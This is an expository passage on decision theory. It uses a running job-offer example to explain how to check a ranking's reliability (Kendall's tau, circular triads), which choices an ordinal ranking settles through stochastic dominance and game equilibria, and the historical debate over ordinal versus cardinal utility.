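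Dery analysed the answers of 244 students. In the sessions with ten projects, each student gave ten grades and made 11 to 14 comparisons on average. Without grades, ordering ten projects takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. Dery reports that the method cut comparisons by 62% to 77% relative to comparing every pair, but no sensible sorting method requires comparing every pair. This reduction also depends on trusting the grades. If a student grades one project 5 and a later one 4, the program never has the student compare the two, even if the later project was actually better.

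### Repeating the ranking

When people choose between two items they rated equally, they may be revealing a real preference that the ratings were too coarse to show, or making one up because the program requires an answer. Asking again helps to tell these apart, since a real preference is more likely to produce the same answer twice.

Suppose the woman ranked her offers A, B, C, D, E last week. The adviser shuffles the cards and asks her to rank them again, and this time she writes A, C, B, E, D. Kendall's tau, a measure by the statistician Maurice Kendall, compares the two lists pair by pair:

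τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

She has reversed B and C, and also D and E. The other eight pairs are in the same order as before, so

τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

Two identical lists would give 1, and a complete reversal would give −1.

The adviser should also look at which pairs changed. If the second list had been C, A, B, D, E, tau would again be 0.6, because only the order of A and C and the order of B and C would have changed. But her favourite would now be C instead of A. If the adviser is about to accept a job on her behalf, a change of favourite matters much more than two swaps further down.

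For a list of five outcomes, Kendall's tau is a weak test of whether the respondent paid attention. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 give a tau of at least 0.6, so someone who ordered the outcomes at random would score that high about 12% of the time. For ten outcomes, the chance falls below 1%.

The adviser has to choose when to repeat the question. If the client ranks the offers again after ten minutes, she may just remember her first list. After a month, she may have changed her mind for good reasons, such as meeting the manager at C. So the adviser should ask about any changes before treating them as mistakes.

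Shuffling the cards guards against a different error, mistaking ties for stable preferences. This happens when she leaves tied cards in the order she finds them and the adviser lays them out the same way each time. Zhao and colleagues randomised the starting order of the hotels for every set. Dery checked for a related bias, whether students who had given several projects the same grade tended to prefer those they had seen first or last. The results were no different from what random ordering would produce.

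The ranking tool by Zintgraf and colleagues includes a kind of retest, because people can rearrange the earlier items whenever they add a new one. If someone reverses a pair, the program keeps both answers and treats the contradiction as noise. Zintgraf and colleagues found that deleting the contradictory answers did not significantly change the results.

### Looking for circles

The woman can give the same list every time and still have circular preferences. If three of her offers differ only in pay and commute, she might prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first when she compares them in pairs.

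| Offer | Salary | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| B | €40,000 | 20 minutes |
| C | €41,000 | 30 minutes |
| D | €42,000 | 40 minutes |

She thinks a difference of €1,000 in pay is too small to matter, so she then takes the job with the shorter commute. If the difference is €2,000, she takes the better-paid job. She therefore prefers B to C and C to D, but D to B. When she sorts the three cards, she has to put one on top, and the finished list doesn't show the cycle. Rankings made with binary insertion or Dery's grade-then-compare method don't show it either.

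The adviser can look for circles by asking about some pairs again without the list in view. Offers two or more places apart are the best to ask about, because reversing two neighbours only produces a different order. Suppose she ranked B, C, D but now says that D is better than B. The adviser then asks her to compare B with C and C with D. If she prefers B to C and C to D, as on her list, she has a circle. If she prefers C to both B and D, her answers fit the order C, D, B, and the original list had B too high.

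If the adviser has asked about all ten pairs, a single number can summarise how consistent the answers are. A circular triad is a set of three outcomes whose preferences run in a circle, such as B, C and D in the example. Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith defined the coefficient of consistence as

ζ = 1 − d / d_max,

where d is the number of circular triads in the answers and d_max is the largest number possible. For n outcomes, d_max is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. With five offers, it is (125 − 5)/24 = 5. If the only circle is the one among B, C and D, the coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

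The adviser can find d by counting how many comparisons each offer won, without checking every triad. An offer with w wins contributes w(w − 1)/2, and subtracting the sum of these from the total number of triads gives d. In the example, A won four comparisons, B, C and D won two each, and E won none. Five offers contain ten triads, so

d = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1.

One wrong answer can lower the coefficient a lot or not at all, depending on the pair. If she follows her list on every question except that she picks E over A, she creates three circles, one each with B, C and D. The coefficient drops to 0.4, although she may only have clicked the wrong button. If she reverses B and C instead, it stays at 1. So when the coefficient is low, the adviser should first repeat the questions whose answers conflict with the list. With five offers, a score of 0.8 isn't very impressive, because someone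 who answered all ten questions by tossing a coin would average 0.5 and score 0.8 or higher nearly a quarter of the time.

### Whether the lower places are less reliable

People may take more care over the top of a list than the bottom. Much of the research on this treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best of five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. Researchers use many people's rankings to estimate how strongly attributes such as pay influence these choices. If people choose the same way throughout, the estimates should be about the same whether they are based on first choices alone or on the whole ranking.

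*The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) reviews several studies in which the estimates changed with the places in the ranking that were used. Chapman and Staelin (1982) found that the estimates depended on how many places they included. Hausman and Ruud (1987) observed that the estimated influence of the attributes often shrinks steadily as lower places are added, as if people were less certain about the outcomes they like less. They proposed a model in which the amount of noise can differ from place to place. Ben-Akiva and colleagues (1992) allowed for the possibility that people decide in different ways at different places. Researchers have usually concluded that people find it a strain to rank several items and easier to identify what they like best.

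Yan and Yoo show that the same pattern can appear when everyone ranks perfectly. They simulated people who ranked alternatives by their utilities without error. Part of each utility came from the alternative's attributes, and the rest was a random amount representing influences researchers cannot see. When Yan and Yoo drew these random amounts from the lopsided distribution that the usual model assumes, the attributes had about the same estimated influence at every place in the ranking.

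They then replaced it with an ordinary bell curve of the same spread. In samples of 500 people ranking five alternatives, the estimated influence of the attributes on the second choice was now 82% of their influence on the first, falling to 71% for the third choice and 63% for the fourth. A standard test for inconsistent ranking, which should give a false alarm in 5% of samples, gave one in about 95%. People in real surveys may still be less careful with the lower places, but shrinking estimates are poor evidence of this unless researchers know the model's assumptions are right.

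Retests do not rely on those assumptions, because they compare people's answers with their own earlier answers. More swaps near the bottom may mean that the person ranked those outcomes carelessly, or that the lower outcomes are closer together in value. People also don't always work from the top down. If the woman picks her favourite and her last choice first and then sorts the rest, the middle of her list may be the least reliable part. Her retest of A, C, B, E, D had one swap in the middle and one at the bottom, which is too little evidence to tell these explanations apart.

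### Repairing the ranking

The right repair depends on what the checks turned up.

| What the adviser sees | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| B and C keep changing places, but nothing else moves | They are tied, nearly tied or hard to compare | Allow a tie or a blank |
| Offers move several places between rankings | The list is too long, or she hasn't formed her preferences yet | Shorten the list, or give her more time and information |
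| The top stays the same while the lower places change | She cares less about the lower offers, or they are close in value | Stop at the top k |
| Her order follows the layout of the cards | She is leaving cards where she finds them | Shuffle the cards and ask again |
| Separate comparisons form a circle | Her way of comparing changes from pair to pair | Show her the circle |

Allowing one tie loses little information, since nine of the ten pairs are still ranked. But the adviser may want to know whether she finds B and C equally good or has no view on how they compare. The adviser can test this by asking her to imagine that B pays €200 more. If B and C were equal, the extra money should make B better. If she still cannot choose, the adviser has reason to leave the pair blank instead of recording a tie. It is better to offer ties only after she has tried to order the cards, because people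 who can easily give equal marks often do so even when they have a preference.

Shortening the list saves more time than asking people to rank only their top choices. Zhao and colleagues estimate that cutting a list from ten hotels to five saves about 27 seconds, while showing all ten and asking for only the top five saves about seven. In the second case, people still have to read every description. In a survey, the elicitor can also give each respondent a smaller part of the task, but then needs more respondents. Ouaguenouni and colleagues study this trade-off.

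The better reason to stop at the top k is that the adviser doesn't want to rely on an order she might reverse tomorrow. The adviser can also ask which outcome comes last, as the interviewers did with the thirteen qualities, because a standard gamble requires the worst outcome. With ten offers, the top three in order and the worst one settle 30 of the 45 pairs, and she never has to sort the six in between.

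If her answers form a circle, the adviser can show her all three together and ask whether she wants to change any. In the example with pay and commutes, she may decide that €1,000 matters after all, or that €2,000 isn't worth an extra twenty minutes. If she stands by all three answers, no order of B, C and D can represent them. The adviser can then leave those three offers unordered and record that A is above them and E below them, which settles seven of the ten pairs.

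## Which decisions a ranking settles

Once the woman's ranking, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E, has held up under checking, the adviser can use it to make some decisions for her without asking anything more. The ranking is enough whenever she knows what each option will lead to, but only sometimes enough when chance or another person's choice affects the result.

### Choosing when the results are certain

If she can have any available offer by accepting it, she should take the one highest on her list. If A is gone, that is B, and if B is gone too, it is C. Five offers form 26 sets of two or more, and the adviser can use her ranking to find the best offer in every one. An adviser who had asked only for her favourite could do this for the 15 sets that include A, but not for the other 11.

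She should take B over C whether B is far better or only slightly better. But this holds only if her preference between B and C doesn't depend on whether A is available. Suppose she liked B partly because she could move from there to A in a few years. If A closes down, B loses some of its appeal and may fall below C. The adviser should then ask about B again, because it is no longer the outcome she ranked.

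The adviser also cannot pursue the offers in ranked order if trying for one risks losing another. For example, waiting for A risks losing C if C must be accepted or declined today.

### Comparing lotteries

Suppose two recruiters offer to represent her and she can sign with only one. Each will get her exactly one of the five jobs, with these probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
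| First recruiter (P) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second recruiter (Q) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

She should sign with the first. The two lotteries are the same except that P gives 0.1 more probability to A and 0.1 less to D. Most pairs of lotteries are harder to compare by eye, but we can derive a general test by writing expected utility in terms of gaps.

Number the outcomes from 1 (best) to n (worst). Let uₖ be the utility of outcome k, and let gₖ = uₖ − uₖ₊₁ be the gap between it and the next one down. Whatever happens, she gets at least uₙ, the utility of the worst outcome. If she gets outcome n − 1 or better, she also gains the lowest gap, and so on up the list, so she gains gap gₖ exactly when she gets one of the top k outcomes. If Pₖ is the chance that lottery P gives her a top-k outcome, then

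EU(P) = uₙ + P₁g₁ + P₂g₂ + … + Pₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁.

*Loss Aversion and State-Dependent Linear Utility Functions for Monetary Returns* (2024) uses the same form for lotteries over money. Subtracting the corresponding formula for Q removes uₙ:

EU(P) − EU(Q) = (P₁ − Q₁)g₁ + (P₂ − Q₂)g₂ + … + (Pₙ₋₁ − Qₙ₋₁)gₙ₋₁.

The adviser can calculate every bracket from the probabilities. The gaps are unknown but all above zero. For the two recruiters:

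| Chance of | P | Q | P − Q | Gap it multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.1 | A to B |
| A or B | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | B to C |
| A, B or C | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 | C to D |
| A, B, C or D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | D to E |

The difference in expected utility is 0.1 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃), which is positive for every utility function that fits her ranking.

Economists say that P first-order stochastically dominates Q if P has at least as high a chance of a top-k outcome for every k, and a higher chance for some k. The ranking settles the choice between two different lotteries only if one of them dominates the other. If P is ahead at one k and Q at another, the adviser can make either lottery come out better by assuming that the utility gap between outcomes k and k+1 is very large at the k where that lottery is ahead, and that the other gaps are tiny. Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2024), in *Unambiguous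 Efficiency of Random Allocations*, state formally that one lottery dominates another exactly when every utility function that fits the ranking gives it a higher expected utility. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) pictures this as agreement among people: one lottery dominates another if everyone who ranks the outcomes as she does and maximises expected utility would choose it.

As Heo and colleagues point out, a conclusion based on dominance holds for anyone who always likes to move probability from a worse outcome to a better one, even if she doesn't value lotteries by their expected utility. So critics of expected utility theory can usually accept the adviser's choice of recruiter.

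Whether the ranking settles the choice depends on the probabilities. The recruiters have the same chance of leaving her with E, so P only ties with Q in the last row. If the first recruiter's chance of E were 0.11 and the chance of D 0.09, P would fall behind in that row and the ranking would no longer settle the choice. An adviser who isn't sure of the order of B and C can run the test both ways. The chance of A or C is also 0.6 under P and 0.5 under Q, so P wins with either order.

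### When neither lottery dominates

The test also shows why the ranking did not settle the earlier choice between C for sure and an even chance of A or E.

| Chance of | C for sure | A or E | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A or B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A, B or C | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| A, B, C or D | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

C is better if g₃ + g₄ is larger than g₁ + g₂, meaning that C is more than halfway up from E to A. The ranking is consistent with C being above or below that halfway point.

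The ranking also cannot settle her choice between a sure outcome and a lottery that could turn out either better or worse. Even a 99.9% chance of A with a 0.1% chance of E does not dominate a certain C. She would be right to turn that gamble down only if C's utility were above 0.999 on a scale where E is 0 and A is 1. The adviser may think this very unlikely, but that is a judgment about the gaps between her utilities, and the ranking provides no evidence for it.

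With three outcomes, the only missing information is the ratio of two gaps. Suppose that only A, C and E are possible, and an option raises her chance of A by a and her chance of E by e, while lowering her chance of C by a + e. She gains if a times the gap from A to C is more than e times the gap from C to E. Heo and colleagues draw this as a triangle in which each point is a lottery. Around any point, one region contains the lotteries that dominate it, another contains those it dominates, and two more contain those that the ranking doesn't place above or below it. The lotteries she finds exactly as good as that point form a line through these last two regions, and the slope of the line depends on the ratio of her gaps.

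A ranking settles a smaller share of choices when it covers more outcomes. If we pick two lotteries over n outcomes at random, with every assignment of probabilities equally likely, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/n. That is 67% for three outcomes, 40% for five and 20% for ten. Real options are not random, and two recruiters with similar contacts may be easier to compare than two random lotteries.

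A small change in two lotteries can determine whether a ranking is enough to compare them. Meir (2016), in *Random Tie-breaking with Stochastic Dominance*, considers a voter who has to compare sets of tied candidates when the winner will be picked at random. With the job offers, an even chance of A or C dominates an even chance of B or D. If C and D trade places, neither lottery dominates, because an even chance of A or D gives her a better chance of A, while an even chance of B or C guarantees her one of the top three.

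The adviser can sometimes reject an option that no single alternative dominates. Suppose the options are C for sure, an even chance of A or E, and a lottery R with a 20% chance of A, 50% of C and 30% of E. If A is worth 1, E is worth 0 and C is worth c, then R is worth 0.2 + 0.5c. R is better than the even gamble only if c is above 0.6, and better than C only if c is below 0.4, so at least one of the other two options is always better than R, though the ranking doesn't show which. To catch such cases, the adviser can test each option against mixtures of the others. A coin toss between C and the even gamble gives a 25% chance of A, 50% of C and 25% of E, which dominates R.

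An option is not necessarily best just because nothing dominates it. Heo and colleagues make a similar criticism of research on allocating objects by lottery, where planners often ask people only for rankings. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001) count an allocation as efficient if no other allocation dominates it for everyone whose lottery would change. This guarantees efficiency only for some of the utility functions that fit the rankings, and people's actual utility functions may not be among them. Heo and colleagues propose a stricter standard that requires the allocation to be efficient for every utility function that fits the rankings.

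### When the result depends on someone else

In game theory, a game is a situation where the outcome depends on the choices of two or more people. In some games, a player's ranking settles what to do even if the player doesn't know what the others will choose. Bonanno's (2015) textbook describes a television show in which Sarah and Steven each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they get $50,000 each. If only one steals, that player gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything.

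If Sarah cares only about her own money, stealing is at least as good for her as splitting, whatever Steven does. If she instead ranks the even split first, taking everything second, Steven taking everything third and nobody winning last, splitting is better for her whatever he does. An adviser needs to know Sarah's actual ranking, but not how strongly she prefers one outcome to another or any probabilities. Bonanno warns that even game theorists sometimes assume players are selfish without asking.

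In other games, the best choice depends on what the other player does. Suppose the woman and her husband each have a job offer in Lyon and another in Paris. Both must sign a contract tonight, and they cannot reach each other. Both care most about living in the same city, but she prefers Lyon and he prefers Paris. She ranks living together in Lyon first, living together in Paris second, and living apart last, whichever city each is in.

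A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both signing in Lyon is an equilibrium, and so is both signing in Paris, because anyone who switched alone would end up living apart from the other. These are pure equilibria, in which nobody chooses at random. Whether a pair of choices is a pure equilibrium depends only on each player's order, so making the woman's preference for Lyon stronger or weaker doesn't affect which pairs qualify. The rankings do not settle which of the two equilibria the couple should aim for.

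Finding pure equilibria doesn't require a complete ranking. *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) notes that each player only has to rank their own actions for each possible choice by the others. The woman has to say which city she would choose if her husband signed in Lyon, and which if he signed in Paris. She never has to compare being together in Lyon with being together in Paris, because she cannot move from one outcome to the other by herself.

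The order may not be enough to settle a decision if the game itself involves chance. In another of Bonanno's examples, two people bid either $100 or $200 for a painting. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss decides ties. The first bidder would most like to win at $100, then to win at $200, then to lose. She expects her rival to bid $100, so bidding $200 would guarantee a win, while bidding $100 would give her an even chance of her best or worst outcome. With Bonanno's utilities of 4, 2 and 1, she should bid $100, which has an expected utility of 2.5, compared with 2 for bidding $200. If winning at $200 had a utility of 3, she should bid $200, though her ranking would be the same.

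*α-Rank-Collections* (2022) shows how much players' cardinal utilities can matter, using three versions of the game Hawk–Dove that differ in these utilities. Each player can be aggressive (Hawk) or give way (Dove). In one version, the only equilibrium is for both to play Hawk. Another has two pure equilibria, each with one Hawk and one Dove, and a third equilibrium in which players randomise. In the remaining version, the only equilibrium has player 1 as Hawk and player 2 as Dove. In the usual story behind the game, two Hawks fight and either may win or get hurt, so a player facing a Hawk has to compare giving way with a lottery.

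### Equilibria in which players randomise

A mixed strategy is a plan to choose actions at random with set probabilities. In a mixed equilibrium, a player who randomises between two actions must expect the same utility from both, because otherwise they would do better by dropping the worse one.

Return to the couple. Let the woman's utility be 1 for Lyon together, x for Paris together and 0 for living apart, where x is between 0 and 1. If her husband signs in Lyon with probability q, her expected utility is q from signing in Lyon and (1 − q)x from signing in Paris. These are equal when

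q = x / (1 + x).

If x is 0.9, she likes Paris almost as much as Lyon, and he must choose Lyon with probability 0.47. If x is 0.1, her ranking is the same, but the probability is only 0.09.

In this equilibrium, he chooses Lyon less often when she wants it more. If Lyon is much better for her than Paris, she will sign there unless he is very unlikely to be there, so only a low q makes her indifferent. Bonanno observes that a player gains nothing from randomising in a mixed equilibrium, and that its only purpose is to keep the other player indifferent. An adviser would therefore need the woman's gaps, not the husband's, to calculate his probability.

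The adviser can still use her ranking to find a range for the value of q that makes her indifferent between signing in Lyon and signing in Paris. If q is 0.5 or more, Lyon dominates Paris, because it gives her at least as good a chance of being together and a better chance of her favourite outcome. The value must therefore be below 0.5, and where it lies between 0 and 0.5 depends on the gaps. The gaps also strongly affect how often the couple end up in the same city. If the husband's utilities mirror hers, this happens about half the time when x is 0.9, but only about 17% of the time when x is 0.1.

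Some games, such as rock–paper–scissors, have no pure equilibrium because at least one player could always have done better by choosing differently. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise, but finding one usually requires cardinal utilities. Conitzer (2024), in *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games*, concludes that rankings give little guidance on how to play when there are no pure equilibria. Rock–paper–scissors is an exception because it is symmetrical. If both players choose each action a third of the time, every action gives the same chances of a win, a draw and a loss, so neither player can gain by switching, however much they prefer a win to a draw or a draw to a loss.

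That no longer works against an opponent who favours one action. Suppose the opponent plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%.

| Reply | Win | Draw | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Scissors | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Paper | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Rock and scissors both dominate paper. But rock wins and loses more often than scissors, so the choice between them depends on how good a draw is compared with a win and a loss.

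Gemp and colleagues propose replacing expected utility with a voting rule. They treat each action the opponent might take as a group of voters, sized in proportion to the action's probability. Everyone in the group ranks the replies to that action as the player does. The Borda count gives a reply two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Rock then averages 1.15 points, scissors 1.05 and paper 0.8, so rock is the best reply. Gemp and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if the voting rule meets a continuity condition, as the Borda count does.

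This makes it possible to define mixed equilibria from rankings alone, but it does not recover the player's own gaps. Scoring a draw as one point out of two places it exactly halfway between losing and winning. A rule that gave one point to every reply except the worst would choose scissors. The elicitor therefore sets the gaps for the player by choosing the voting rule.

Conitzer avoids assuming any gaps by turning to settings such as repeated games, where players can agree on how to play and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. If every player prefers the agreed result to the best they could get while being punished, and cares enough about future rounds, nobody has a reason to break the agreement. When the rankings establish that preference, the agreement is an equilibrium for every utility function that fits the rankings. This is a stronger guarantee than a voting rule offers, but it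 doesn't help a couple who will sign their contracts once.

Shapley (1967) argues in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* that a theory of the value of a bargaining game needs cardinal utilities, because bargainers have to decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". If the couple could talk before signing, his willingness to trade Paris for something else would depend on how much he preferred Paris, which his ranking doesn't show.

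### A test to apply before asking for more

Before relying on a ranking to make a decision, an adviser can take these steps:

1. List the options and every outcome each could lead to. If the person has not ranked one of those outcomes, ask where it belongs.
2. If every option leads to one outcome for certain, choose the option with the highest-ranked outcome.
3. If chance is involved, write down each option's probability of a top-1 outcome, a top-2 outcome and so on. If one option is at least as good as every other in every row, choose it. Otherwise, discard any option that another option, or a mixture of others, dominates.
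4. If other people's choices matter, look for an action that is best whatever they do. If there is none but their choices are predictable, find the best reply, using step 3 if chance also plays a part. If someone has to randomise, expect to need gaps.
5. If two or more options remain, look at the rows where they trade places, since those contain the gaps to ask about. For C against an even chance of A or E, the adviser only has to find out whether C is more than halfway from E to A.

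## What strength of preference means and why an order omits it

The adviser could not choose between C for sure and an even chance of A or E, because the answer depends on the gaps between the woman's utilities. Even close study of her ranking would not reveal these gaps, because the ranking would be the same whatever their sizes.

### One ranking, many utility functions

Let u be a utility function for her ranking, so that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when she prefers X to Y. Let f be any strictly increasing function, meaning that it turns a larger number into a larger result. Then

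f(u(X)) > f(u(Y)) exactly when u(X) > u(Y),

and so exactly when she prefers X to Y. The transformed numbers f(u) are therefore also a utility function for her ranking. Doubling and adding ten both qualify as f, and so does a function that stretches one part of the scale and squeezes another.

We can also start by choosing any four positive numbers as the gaps between neighboring utilities. If we give E a utility of zero and add the gaps one at a time to get the utilities of D, C, B and A, the offers always rank A, B, C, D, E. Fixing the scale at 0 for E and 1 for A still leaves three utilities unknown, or n − 2 for a ranking of n outcomes.

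Here are two functions that fit her ranking:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Even chance of A or E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second function | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the first function, she has four good offers and one that she dreads. She should take C rather than gamble, because 0.8 is more than 0.5. With the second, she has one dream job and four poor substitutes, and she should gamble, because 0.2 is less than 0.5. She would answer all ten pairwise comparisons the same way under either function, so the adviser cannot learn which one is hers by asking her to rank the offers, even repeatedly.

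### Three uses for the gaps

Braziunas and Boutilier give three reasons for wanting strength of preference as well as an order. The first is that people trade outcomes off against prices, as the woman would have to if employer B reopened its vacancy at lower pay.

The second reason is that some attributes are uncertain. If employer D will decide whether she works in Lyon or Lille only after she signs, accepting D's offer is a lottery, even though she is certain to get the job if she accepts.

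The third reason is that an elicitor with incomplete information may want to estimate how bad a mistake could be. If the adviser recommends B to her and A turns out to have been available, she loses a tenth of the distance between her worst and best offers under the first function and seven tenths under the second. An adviser who has only the order cannot tell her whether avoiding that mistake is worth another twenty minutes of questions.

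The price example is weaker evidence than it seems that gaps are needed, because asking her to rank B at the lower pay is another question about order. Economists called ordinalists built a theory of choice on such questions.

### The ordinalist case

Nineteenth-century economists treated utility as an amount of satisfaction. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory, describes doubts that arose at the start of the twentieth century about how anyone could find out whether an outcome has utility 5, 500 or −27, and what it would mean to say so. Vilfredo Pareto and other ordinalists argued that the only secure basis for claims about utility is what people choose.

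Two shoppers whose utility functions over every possible basket of goods differ only by an increasing transformation will buy the same basket if they face the same prices and have the same income. If economists want utility only to explain what people buy and the prices that result, the sizes of the gaps between utilities make no observable difference. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, describe how this argument came to dominate economics after Pareto, with strong support from John Hicks and Roy Allen in 1934.

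Economists had long said that each extra orange adds less utility than the one before, but the argument made this idea meaningless. If someone prefers more oranges to fewer, the utilities of one, two and three oranges could be 1, 1.4 and 1.7, or they could be 1, 4 and 9. Both sets of numbers give the same ranking, but each extra orange adds less utility in the first set and more in the second.

Ordinalists could do without this idea because they had a replacement, the rate at which a person would swap a little of one good for a little of another. Suppose one minute less commuting adds 0.02 to the woman's utility and an extra €100 in pay adds 0.01. She would then give up €200 in pay for one minute less commuting. If an increasing transformation triples small changes around that point, the numbers become 0.06 and 0.03, and she would still give up €200. Her choices can reveal this rate without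 any measure of how much more she prefers one outcome to another.

The Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory* takes a stricter view, arguing that nobody can measure a psychological magnitude without an objective unit and that an actual choice can demonstrate only that a person preferred one alternative to another. But people feel able to compare the strength of their preferences. Lionel Robbins, a leading ordinalist, admitted that he could judge whether his preference for a Rembrandt over a Holbein was stronger than his preference for the Holbein over a Munnings. The economist Oskar Lange had already pointed out in 1934 that choices between outcomes do not reveal such judgments. Robbins would choose the Rembrandt over the Holbein, and the Holbein over the Munnings, whichever preference was stronger.

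Even so, the modern idea of cardinal utility came out of ordinalism. Moscati's *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* traces it to a discussion Pareto began about whether people can rank changes from one combination of goods to another. The discussion was liveliest between 1934 and 1938, and its participants asked what would follow if a person ranked changes as well as outcomes.

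### Ranking differences

One way to measure strength of preference is to ask a person to compare exchanges, such as moving from C up to B and moving from E up to D, and say which is the greater improvement. Franz Alt proposed this approach in 1936, building on work by Ragnar Frisch. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet set out conditions for measuring strength this way in 1955, and David Krantz and colleagues included the approach in a general theory of measurement in 1971.

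Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, state the result. If the comparisons meet certain conditions, there is a function v such that moving from x to w is a greater improvement than moving from z to y exactly when

v(w) − v(x) > v(y) − v(z).

They call v a measurable value function. Any other function that fits the comparisons must have the form a·v + b, with a > 0, so only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary.

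Some of the conditions resemble those for ranking outcomes. The person must be able to compare any two improvements, and the comparisons must not be circular. Combining improvements must also preserve their order. If moving from E to D is better than moving from H to G, and moving from D to C is better than moving from G to F, then moving from E to C must be better than moving from H to F. The remaining conditions ensure that the outcomes are numerous and varied enough to divide the scale into equal steps.

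Suppose several jobs differ only in pay, which ranges from €30,000 to €60,000. The woman says that going from €30,000 to €35,000 is as great an improvement as going from €35,000 to €42,000, from €42,000 to €50,000, or from €50,000 to €60,000. The five salaries must then have equally spaced values, such as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Squaring these values gives 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, which keeps the salaries in the same order but makes the last step seven times as large as the first. Her comparisons of differences therefore rule out squaring, which her ranking allowed. With smaller steps, the adviser could place any salary on the scale as precisely as the woman could judge.

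Five job offers don't provide such fine steps. If the only outcomes are A, C and E, the adviser can ask her whether A is further above C than C is above E. Her answer shows whether C is above or below the midpoint between A and E, but not its exact value.

The case for this approach is that it measures strength of preference directly. Everyone in the dispute accepts that numbers can represent consistent judgments about which outcome is better. If people also judge consistently which improvement is greater, it seems arbitrary not to represent those judgments with numbers too. The ordinalist can reply that judgments about improvements come from introspection and that nobody can check them against behaviour. Dyer and Sarin concede that observing choices cannot verify them.

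One attempted solution is to observe what people will pay. If she would pay more to exchange C for B than E for D, the first exchange may be the greater improvement. But this inference works only if the value of money to her doesn't depend on which job she has. If E pays very badly, she might be unwilling to give up much cash for D, however much better D is. Abdellaoui and colleagues object that attempts to tie strength to choice through side payments, hours of labour or repeated choices all rest on similar assumptions, and so assume the cardinal utility they are meant to establish. Suppes also hoped to base preference differences on choices, a position that Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call choice-based cardinalism and in which they see both promise and limits.

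### Ranking lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach relies on preferences between lotteries, which people reveal whenever they choose under risk. In the standard gamble, the woman liked C exactly as much as a 60% chance of A with E otherwise, which gave C a utility of 0.6. If the adviser squares her utilities, C falls to 0.36 while A and E stay at 1 and 0, so the offers keep their order. But the even gamble between A and E, worth 0.5, now ranks above C, although she prefers C. As with differences, her answers rule out the transformation.

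The adviser can get the same information from an ordinary ranking query with a longer list. Suppose the adviser writes ten gambles on cards, each giving A with some chance and E otherwise, with the chance of A rising from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points. She then ranks them together with A, C and E. If C lands between the 55% and 65% gambles, its utility is between 55% and 65% of the way from E's to A's. With a hundred gambles spaced one point apart, the adviser could place it within one percentage point. She still says only which items are better, not by how much. A ranking omits the gaps when it covers only the outcomes themselves, but the order alone determines them if she ranks a rich enough set of lotteries or differences between outcomes.

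HET Website's *The Early Debates* recounts that Paul Samuelson and William Baumol at first condemned expected utility because it seemed to bring back the measurable satisfaction that Pareto had got rid of. Their worry eased once it became clear that the utilities of outcomes are derived from preferences between lotteries. If the adviser calculates the expected utility of every lottery and then squares the totals, C for sure drops from 0.6 to 0.36 and the even gamble from 0.5 to 0.25, so C still ranks higher. The totals are therefore as ordinal as any other ranking, and Baumol later called the result "the cardinal utility which is ordinal".

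The gaps also depend on the decision to combine utilities by multiplying them by their probabilities and adding. *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion* shows that other kinds of average can represent the same preferences, each with its own utilities. Put the woman's utilities on a scale from 1 to 2, so that E is 1, C is 1.6 and A is 2. Now replace each utility u with −1/u, which gives −1, −0.625 and −0.5, and use the harmonic mean instead of the ordinary one. The even gamble is then worth

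1 / (0.5/(−0.5) + 0.5/(−1)) = −0.667,

which is again below C. This method always agrees with expected utility about which lottery is better, because it turns every expected utility U into −1/U, and that is an increasing transformation. Yet C is 60% of the way from E to A on the first scale and 75% of the way on the second.

An adviser who only wants to choose lotteries for her can ignore the second scale, since ordinary averages are simpler and lead to the same choices. The second scale matters if someone claims that the 60% figure shows how much she likes C. Her choices between lotteries don't support that claim without a separate argument for using the ordinary average.

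### When gambles and differences disagree

In an example from Dyer and Sarin, someone is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight or none. The gamble offers four oranges on average, so by the usual definition this person is risk-averse. But suppose the first three oranges improve things for them as much as the next five. Three oranges are then halfway in value between none and eight, and the person is valuing the gamble at the average value of its two prizes. They may be indifferent because the later oranges are worth less to them, not because they dislike risk.

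The two measures could differ for someone else. The woman might say that C is halfway between E and A, but still want a 60% chance of A before giving up C for a gamble between A and E. Her value for C is then 0.5 and her utility is 0.6. Dyer and Sarin call her relatively risk averse, meaning that she dislikes the risk itself, beyond how she values the outcomes.

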